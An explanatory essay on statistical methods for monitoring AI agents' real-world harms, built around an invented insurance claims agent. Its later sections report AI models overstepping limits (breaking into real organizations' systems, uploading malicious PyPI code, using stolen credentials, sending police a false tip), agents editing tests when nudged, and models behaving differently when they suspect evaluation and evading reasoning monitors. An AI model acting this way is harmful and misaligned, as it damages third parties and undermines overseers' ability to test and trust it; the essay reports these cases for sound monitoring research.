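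Testing false dates is one way to look for such problems. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) finds that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, a discussion site they often cite. The researchers compared communities that are "safe for work" with those that are not, then repeated the calculation around three earlier events, including Reddit's stock market flotation. They found no significant change in daily comments around any of these events, but the number of people commenting changed around the flotation in the opposite direction to the main result. For that reason, the researchers call their estimate a lower bound, which is right only if the earlier decline would have continued.

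Staged releases don't leave a comparison group for long. AI Overviews went from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. If everyone gets a system at once, researchers may still find variation in when people start to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies software developers at a company that told all its staff to use AI. The study could not separate the effect of that instruction from other changes at the company at the time, so it compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI. An insurer's departments may likewise start using the agent on different dates.

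### Insurers that share a provider

Adoption dates miss harm that depends on how many insurers use the same agent. If the agent wrongly classes a treatment as experimental, patients of one insurer may be able to switch to another. They can't do so if every local insurer uses that agent, and hospitals may stop offering the treatment altogether. The test for this resembles the neighbourhood comparison for rents:

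Y_irt = a_ir + m_t + β₁Same_irt + β₂Rival_irt + error

Y_irt is the denial rate of insurer i, which uses the agent, in region r and quarter t. Same_irt is the share of the region's other insured patients whose insurers use the same AI provider, and Rival_irt is the share whose insurers use a different one. a_ir and m_t have the same purpose as in the fuel regressions. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is near zero, denials rise with use of that agent, not with use of AI in general. The same regression with treatments received as the outcome would show whether hospitals had changed what they offer.

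In simulated markets, prices seem to depend on which model the companies share. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models from four developers set prices for four competing sellers. The models played 200 rounds without communicating, in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Lee tried 11 combinations of models and ran each 20 times. The table gives the profit gain, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level, and the average price in the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

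| Models setting the four prices | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but earned less than competitive sellers because they lost too many sales at those prices. A monitor that checked only for unusual profits would have missed the market with the highest prices. The insurer's savings would be an equally poor measure of what patients lose because of the claims agent.

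Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Lee reports that only the market in which all four sellers used different models was significantly less collusive than markets in which they all used the same one, and this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested (p = 0.117). Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. The experiment is better evidence that a register of deployments should record the model behind each product, since two insurers may buy from different suppliers whose agents run on the same model.

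### Matched test claims

An auditor can write pairs of claims with the same medical facts and change one detail, such as the patient's postcode or the style of the doctor's letter. As with ride fares, any difference in how the agent handles the two claims, beyond random variation, must come from that detail. Submitting invented claims to a working insurer could be fraud, so the auditor needs the insurer's consent or a test copy of the agent. The copy must use the same model version, instructions and tools as the agent in use.

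Agents' answers can vary a lot by chance. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave data-analysis tasks to agents running nine different models. When two agents with the same model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. An auditor should therefore submit identical claims several times before attributing a difference to postcode.

Insurers and providers can compare two versions of the agent on real claims without exposing patients to the new one. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) describe shadow evaluations in *From More to Better*, in which a company runs its current and candidate models on the same live inputs but shows users only the current model's answer. Suppose the current agent denies 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and the new version approves 200 of those but denies 500 others, for a total of 1,300 denials. Doctors could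 then review the 700 claims on which the two versions disagree.

Shadow evaluation shows what the new version would have decided on every claim, which no comparison between insurers can do. The outcomes of those decisions remain unknown, because patients can't appeal against a denial that never took effect. Shadow evaluation also doesn't show how doctors would change their behaviour after the new version's release.

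### Following agents as a cohort

Jiang and Colditz propose studying AI agents the way epidemiologists study people. A cohort study follows a defined group over time, records behaviour as it arises, and compares later outcomes for members who did and did not behave in a particular way. Such studies helped establish that smoking causes disease, although researchers could not assign people to smoke. In the version for agents, the underlying model corresponds to a person's genes, and the number of completed tasks corresponds to age.

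The researchers gave 200 agents the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a test environment. Each task came with a folder of files and a list of the ones the agent needed. Opening any other file in the folder counted as "curiosity". "Probing" meant going beyond the assignment, for example by searching other folders or attempting something the environment blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 runs and probing in 18%.

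An agent counted as curious only from the moment it opened an unneeded file, and observation of a task ended at the first probe. If an agent opened such a file with its tenth command, it could not have probed during the first nine, because a probe would have ended the observation. Counting it as curious from the start would have added nine probe-free commands to the curious group and made curiosity look less risky than it was.

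The main result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the probability of probing after curiosity earlier in the same task, and p₀ is the probability for an agent that has never been curious. The estimated odds ratio was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjusting for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already issued. If p₀ were 10%, p₁ would be about 18%, with an interval from 11% to 28%. The data therefore support some association, but the estimate of its strength is imprecise.

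Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events (interval 5% to 38%). This assumes that curiosity causes probing, which may well be wrong. An agent that gets stuck may look for help first in its own folder and then outside it, in which case the difficulty causes both the curiosity and the probing. Adjusting for the task removes differences in average difficulty, but not the difficulty that a particular agent happens to have. Locking the extra files might even send agents outside the folder sooner.

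The researchers state that their findings do not describe deployed agents. The design could be applied to the claims agent with few changes, since the agent's logs would record whether it opened a patient's medical records before proposing a denial. A cohort study could compare how often denials made with and without that step are later successfully appealed, for the same model version and type of claim. In a second study, Jiang and Colditz similarly found that agents that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) for each standard deviation increase in checking.

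### Randomizing reviews within a run

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases in an agent's logs is a poor way to tell whether human review prevents mistakes, because people tend to review the hardest cases. Suppose an insurer's agent proposes denying claims, and 12% of the proposed denials that a person reviews first end in a successful appeal, compared with 5% of those nobody reviews, so review seems to do harm. If the insurer instead tossed a coin to decide which proposed denials to review, the figures might be 6% with review and 9% without, which would show that review prevents 3 successful appeals per 100 proposed denials.

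*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for agents that make many decisions in one run. Each time an agent reaches a decision of a chosen type, the system records what has happened so far and randomly decides whether to intervene. An early intervention can change everything that follows, so its effect depends on what happens at later decisions. The paper distinguishes three effects.

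| Effect | Comparison for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Blip with randomized continuation | Reviewing this decision or not, while later reviews stay random |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | Reviewing this decision or not, with no later reviews |
| Policy gain | Reviewing every decision of one kind, against never reviewing |

If e is the probability of review at a given decision, a simple estimate of the blip with randomized continuation is

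average of [A × Y ÷ e − (1 − A) × Y ÷ (1 − e)]

where A is 1 if a review took place and 0 otherwise, and Y is the final outcome of the run. The regret audit for pricing software used recorded probabilities in much the same way. Sawarni and colleagues use a more precise version, which still needs no correct model of how the agent behaves. Estimating the other two effects requires assumptions about how the benefit of review varies with the agent's history. Purely observed runs can suggest where an agent goes wrong, but can't show whether intervening there would have helped.

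In a simulated shop, a customer-service agent running GPT-5 nano succeeded more often with review by a stronger model. Researchers used 2,280 randomized runs to predict the gain from nine review policies, such as reviewing every call for order details. They then ran each policy 456 times. The measured gains were positive for all nine policies and fell within the predicted interval for eight. This is good evidence for the method in that setting.

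They also randomized harmful interventions. After a failed attempt, a coding agent received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that agents become easier to mislead near the end is only suggestive.

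Another experiment estimated the effect of review for 49 groups of tool calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if review did nothing, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. All the experiments used small models on standard tests. An insurer that can't afford to review every denial could run a similar trial on real claims at little cost, but outsiders would need the insurer's help.

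### Records and rights of access

Monitoring the claims agent would require four kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Register of deployments | Each insurer's agent and underlying model, start date and types of claim | Regulator |
| Version history | Dates of changes to the model, instructions and tools | Provider, with a copy for the regulator |
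| Activity logs | What the agent read and proposed, and whether a person overruled it | Insurer |
| Outcome series | Denials, appeals, delays and treatments received | Hospitals, appeal bodies or a public agency |

The register would do for agents what Clark and Ershov's proposed census would do for fuel-pricing software. Chou and colleagues also recommend recording the model version and user population with every experiment, because a result may not apply to the next version. The outcome series should come from someone other than the insurer or provider, since both have an interest in the result. The Medicare study could use health records, and the Wikipedia study could use the counts of visits from search that Wikimedia publishes, which Google doesn't control.

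The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires several of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must register these systems, report serious incidents to the authorities and design the systems to log events automatically. They must also collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Organizations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

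The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't name private insurers' decisions on claims, so these duties may not apply to the invented agent. Six months of logs would also be too little for a study of slow effects. The Act doesn't give outside researchers a general right to see logs or monitoring data. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, which could help with studies of AI Overviews but not of insurers. Patients in the EU could pool copies of their own data, as Uber drivers did in the UK, though the patients who volunteered might be those with the worst experiences.

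In the United States, time limits for prior authorization decisions took effect on 1 January 2026 for most public-sector health plans (Undark, 2026). Plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. The federal rule that set these limits also requires plans to publish yearly figures on approvals, denials, appeals and decision times. Those figures cover the outcomes in the invented example, but annual totals across all services are too coarse to show what changed when an insurer adopted an agent.

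The digital-rights group EFF had to sue the agency that runs Medicare to get details of Medicare's own pilot. It filed the suit in March 2026 and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. They show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and one request went unanswered for 83 days. The companies earn money from denials that patients don't overturn on appeal, and a poor quality score cuts their payment rate by only 5 to 10%. In letters released later, the agency questioned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

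A June letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked the agency for much of the data a proper study would need: the distribution of decision times, the shares of requests approved and denied, and the appeal rate, all by state. Monthly figures starting before the pilot would be even more useful, because researchers could link them to the date when each company's software began making real decisions, which in Ohio was months after the official start.

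## Where the designs fail for AI agents

Monthly figures from every insurer would be of little use if all the insurers adopted the agent in the same month, or if the harm were too rare to show up in them. Fuel and rent studies face these problems too, but AI agents can make these problems worse. A provider can release an agent to all its customers on one day and replace it a few weeks later, and the agent can do serious damage in a single act.

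### When nearly everyone adopts

In the invented insurance example, some insurers never adopted the agent, so every quarter had a comparison group. Suppose those insurers did not exist and all the others had adopted by quarter 5. Until then, the later adopters can serve as the comparison group. Between quarters 2 and 4, the earlier adopters' denial rate rises by 3.3 points and the later adopters' by 0.4, so the estimated effect is 2.9 points, close to the 3.0 found with never-adopters. From quarter 5 onwards, no valid comparison remains, so researchers would miss any further growth in the effect and couldn't estimate the effect on the later adopters at all.

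The best remedy is a holdback, in which a company keeps a random group on the old system after the launch. Chou and colleagues recommend holdbacks for measuring long-term effects. For example, an insurer could send a random 5% of claims to staff for two years. The company has to arrange the holdback before the launch. A holdback also doesn't capture harm that reaches everyone, such as a hospital closing a clinic because the agent denies most of its claims.

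Without a holdback, researchers can compare heavy users with light ones. Suppose one group of insurers gives the agent 80% of its claims and another gives it 20%, and the denial rate rises by 2.4 percentage points more in the first group. If the effect is proportional to use, giving the agent every claim instead of none would raise the denial rate by 2.4 ÷ 0.6 = 4 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful if insurers that wanted to cut costs gave the agent more claims.

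### Updates and new uses

A study that treats all versions of an agent as a single treatment averages their effects. If a version released in January raises denials by 5 points and its replacement in July lowers them by 1 point, the average effect for the year is a 2-point rise. A regulator who acted on that average in December would be restricting an agent that reduces denials.

With a version history, researchers can estimate each version's effect separately. But each estimate then uses less data, so its margin of error grows. A wrong update date biases these estimates in the same way as a misclassified adoption date.

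The agent's effect can change without an update because people find new uses for it. Chou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that a company tests for two weeks on routine debugging. After the launch, users also give it code migrations, which move software from one system to another. Suppose the agent makes serious errors in 2% of debugging tasks and 10% of migrations. If migrations become 30% of its work, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. Researchers could have predicted this increase if the test had included enough migrations, but not by collecting more data on debugging.

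An agent's behaviour may also change as it works. In Jiang and Colditz's experiment, agents opened unneeded files in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the next twelve. Attempts to go beyond the assignment stayed at 17 to 19%. A short study would therefore have overestimated how often agents opened unneeded files, but not how often they tried to go beyond the assignment.

### When the agent affects non-adopters

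Difference-in-differences recovers the effect on adopters minus the spillover onto non-adopters. With AI agents, the spillover can go in either direction. Insurers without the agent may tighten their own rules to match their rivals' savings, or doctors may respond to the agent by documenting every claim more fully, which lowers denials at insurers that don't use it.

The table shows the change in the denial rate, in percentage points, in an invented market where adopters and non-adopters each cover half the patients.

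| Response elsewhere | Effect on adopters | Effect on non-adopters | Estimate | True average effect on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Rivals tighten their rules | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Doctors document claims better | +3 | −1 | +4 | +1.0 |

The estimate is lowest when patients as a whole lose most and highest when they lose least, so a regulator that ranked agents by these estimates would investigate them in the wrong order.

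Comparing regions where insurers use the agent with regions where none do would recover the last column, as comparing whole postcodes did for fuel. This works only if the effects stay within each region, but a national hospital chain may change its paperwork everywhere. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that errors can spread through networks of interacting agents, and that this interference makes causal inference much harder. If hospitals' billing agents learn from one insurer's denials and share what they learn, no region can serve as an unaffected comparison. Researchers could then record which agents deal with each other and measure each insurer's exposure, but they would need to know how far the effects spread.

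### Few providers, many users

Millions of people may use agents that run on models from only a few providers. If one provider's update makes its agent worse, all its customers suffer together, so their outcomes are not independent pieces of evidence. When a study compares providers, the effective number of independent users is

effective sample = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of users, m is the number per provider, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between providers. With four providers, a million users each and a ρ of 0.02, the effective sample is about 200. Doubling each provider's users would leave it at about 200, while adding a fifth provider would raise it to about 250.

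Suppose two of the four providers update their models, and those two then have the largest increases in harmful errors. There are six ways to choose two providers from four, so this result would occur by chance one time in six even if the updates made no difference. To reduce that probability to one in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need at least six providers, three of which had updated. A study that treated the four million users as independent could be badly wrong despite reporting an extremely small margin of error.

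Variation within a provider is more useful. If the provider gives the update to randomly chosen customers first, researchers can compare them with its other customers. The result may still not apply to other providers. The 200 agents that Jiang and Colditz built and followed used only nine models, so even a precise estimate for those agents would be limited evidence about a tenth model.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

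A study that finds no significant harm may simply be too small. Before starting, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that they would have a good chance of finding. For a difference-in-differences study with A adopters and C non-adopters, it is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × s × √(1/A + 1/C)

where s is the standard deviation of the change in the outcome from one insurer to another. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

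Suppose 20 insurers adopt the claims agent, 20 don't, and each handles 1,000 claims a quarter. About 10% of claims end in denial. Even if nothing else changed, chance alone would make an insurer's denial rate differ between two quarters, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If real differences between insurers' trends add another 1.5 points, then

s = √(1.3² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.0

and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 2.0 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.8 points, or 18 extra denials per 1,000 claims.

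If the agent caused 10 extra denials per 1,000, the study would detect the harm only about 35% of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the harm, because an estimate has to reach about 12.5 extra denials per 1,000 to be statistically significant.

Collecting a million claims from each of the same insurers lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 1.8 to 1.3 points, because the extra claims remove almost all the chance variation but not the real differences between insurers. With four insurers in each group instead of 20, and 1,000 claims from each insurer, the minimum detectable effect rises to about 4 points. A monitor that reports "no significant effect" should therefore also publish its minimum detectable effect.

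### Rare events and the rule of three

Denials are common enough to compare as rates. Some of the worst things an agent could do are so rare that a study may not see a single case. If an event has probability p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing nothing:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

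By the rule of three, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks without a disaster could still have a true disaster rate of 3 in 10,000. If its customers give it a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 disasters a day.

A random sample of runs can easily miss rare harmful events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, about 1 in 23,500, one of the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but an error had left the tests connected to the internet. A random check of 10,000 runs would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six. Anthropic would have had to check about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

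The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same model. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same test, and in all four the model attacked the same company.

The average rate can also hide a setting where the event is common. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a similar exercise on one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, roughly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's own review. The two reviews counted slightly different things, but the gap shows that a rate from one setting can be useless in another. Records therefore need to include the conditions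 of each run, such as which tools the agent had and whether it had internet access.

Jiang and Colditz point out that rates can't be calculated from incident reports alone, because the reports leave out the population at risk. Even knowing the population isn't enough if the search misses cases. Anthropic's first scan overlooked one set of the transcripts (logs of what a model did) in which a model had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents already known by then, but no others as serious. This evidence is weaker than it seems from the size of the search, because a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. If a search that catches only half of all events finds none, the highest plausible rate doubles to 6 ÷ n.

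### Repeated tests and false alarms

A monitor has to check its data repeatedly, and each check at the 5% level can raise a false alarm. If a regulator tests each month's data separately and nothing is wrong, it has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each month lowers that chance, because each test overlaps with the previous one, but it stays above 5%.

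| Number of tests on the accumulating data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. Some allow a check at any time, which Chou and colleagues consider useful for catching unexpected failures in AI products. One kind compares how well two rates explain the data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's decisions normally contains a severe error, and a regulator wants to know if the rate has doubled. After n decisions and k severe errors,

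evidence ratio = 2ᵏ × (0.998 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each severe error doubles the ratio, and each decision without one lowers it slightly. The regulator raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20. If the error rate is still normal, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

After 5,000 decisions, 11 severe errors give a ratio of 14 and 12 give a ratio of 28, so the alarm requires 12. A single test planned in advance for that point would require only 10, but the alarm's threshold is higher because it allows a check after every decision. The regulator also has to know the normal error rate. If that rate is actually 1.5 in 1,000, the test will eventually raise an alarm about an agent that has not changed.

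Regulators may also watch many outcomes at once. If one sequential test runs in each of 50 states, two or three of the tests may raise false alarms even when every agent is working normally. Raising each test's threshold from 20 to 1,000 would keep the chance of any false alarm across all 50 below 5%, but the regulator would take longer to notice a real problem.

### Harm that comes before the evidence

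Even a good sequential test raises an alarm only after harm has accumulated. If the severe error rate in the example doubles, the ratio takes roughly 8,000 decisions on average to reach 20. By then, the agent has made about 16 severe errors, eight more than normal. The delay is longer when the outcome appears slowly, as in the German two-station fuel markets, where margins took about a year to rise clearly.

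Chou and colleagues describe the surrogate index, which uses older records to predict a long-term outcome from a short-term one. Suppose past records link every 50 denied scans to one extra hospital admission within a year. If an agent causes 300 extra denials, researchers can predict six extra admissions without waiting a year. The prediction fails if the agent denies different kinds of scans than staff did. If it rejects more of the scans that would have found cancer, six could be far too low.

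A single severe act may produce no trend. In one of the incidents from Anthropic's review, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to access the company's database. The harm to that company would not stand out in a chart of monthly security breaches.

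Anthropic's reports also show how late such acts can come to light.

| Incident | Date | How Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | While gathering transcripts for outside investigators in August | About seven months |
| Three other models broke into real organizations' systems | From April 2026 | In a review prompted by a similar incident at OpenAI, on 24 July | Up to nearly four months |
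| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | In its own test logs, on 28 September | 72 days |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's September 2026 report and the July report it builds on. The July review found all three incidents by the day after it began. The evidence had been in the logs for weeks or months, but nobody had looked for it. Two of the three affected organizations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, but only after other systems had installed it.

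The false tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Others included running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

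In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out purchases and destructive submissions but not filling in forms. Police learned of the false homicide tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been in the website's records all along, marked as spam. Records held by the people affected therefore do not guarantee early detection, because a harmful act can look like ordinary spam.

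For acts like these, the most useful safeguards are monitors that can block an action before it takes effect, together with regular searches of the logs. Anthropic tested two kinds of monitor on the three incidents from July. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that review an agent's written reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as a simulation. These tests used known incidents, so the blocking monitors may do less well on an unanticipated attack.

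### Agents that suspect a test

An AI model may act differently if a situation looks like a test, unlike pricing software at a fuel station, which charges the same price whether or not an economist is recording it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one evaluation in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

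An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can make the results misleading, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose an agent breaks rules in 2% of situations it treats as real and 0.2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will break rules in 0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.27% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary use, it will break rules in 1.82% of ordinary cases, nearly seven times the rate in tests.

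The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring behaviour change with tools that read a model's internal activity. It judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The objection is sound, because a monitor needs to know the effect's size and direction to correct a test result.

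An agent that believes nothing is real may behave worse, as happened in the break-ins, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. Anthropic's July report blamed the break-ins mainly on faulty test arrangements, since the models had been told they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. Its researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

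*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the UK AISI incident. In simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, but the failure rate in such a test is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

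The best available way to measure how an agent's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior is to vary the evidence of a test while keeping everything else fixed. An auditor of the claims agent could give it the same claim with and without signs of a test, such as a patient called "Test Patient", and compare its decisions. This measures only the effect of the signs the auditor chose. If the agent suspects a test in both versions, the comparison will show no difference, even if suspicion affects its decisions.

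Passive records of ordinary use are less exposed to this problem. The claims come from real patients, so nobody has to invent a convincing scenario, and when every case is recorded, nothing distinguishes the monitored cases from the rest. Hospitals' counts of treatments also don't depend on how the agent explains its decisions. Agents' own written records are less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

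Passive records cover only situations that have already arisen. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope, and it thinks the resulting behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Years of ordinary records might therefore contain no example of it. A staged test can create the situation, but the agent may suspect that it is being tested. An agent that behaves badly only when it believes nobody will check may never do so while it knows it is being logged, so even complete logs may contain no example.
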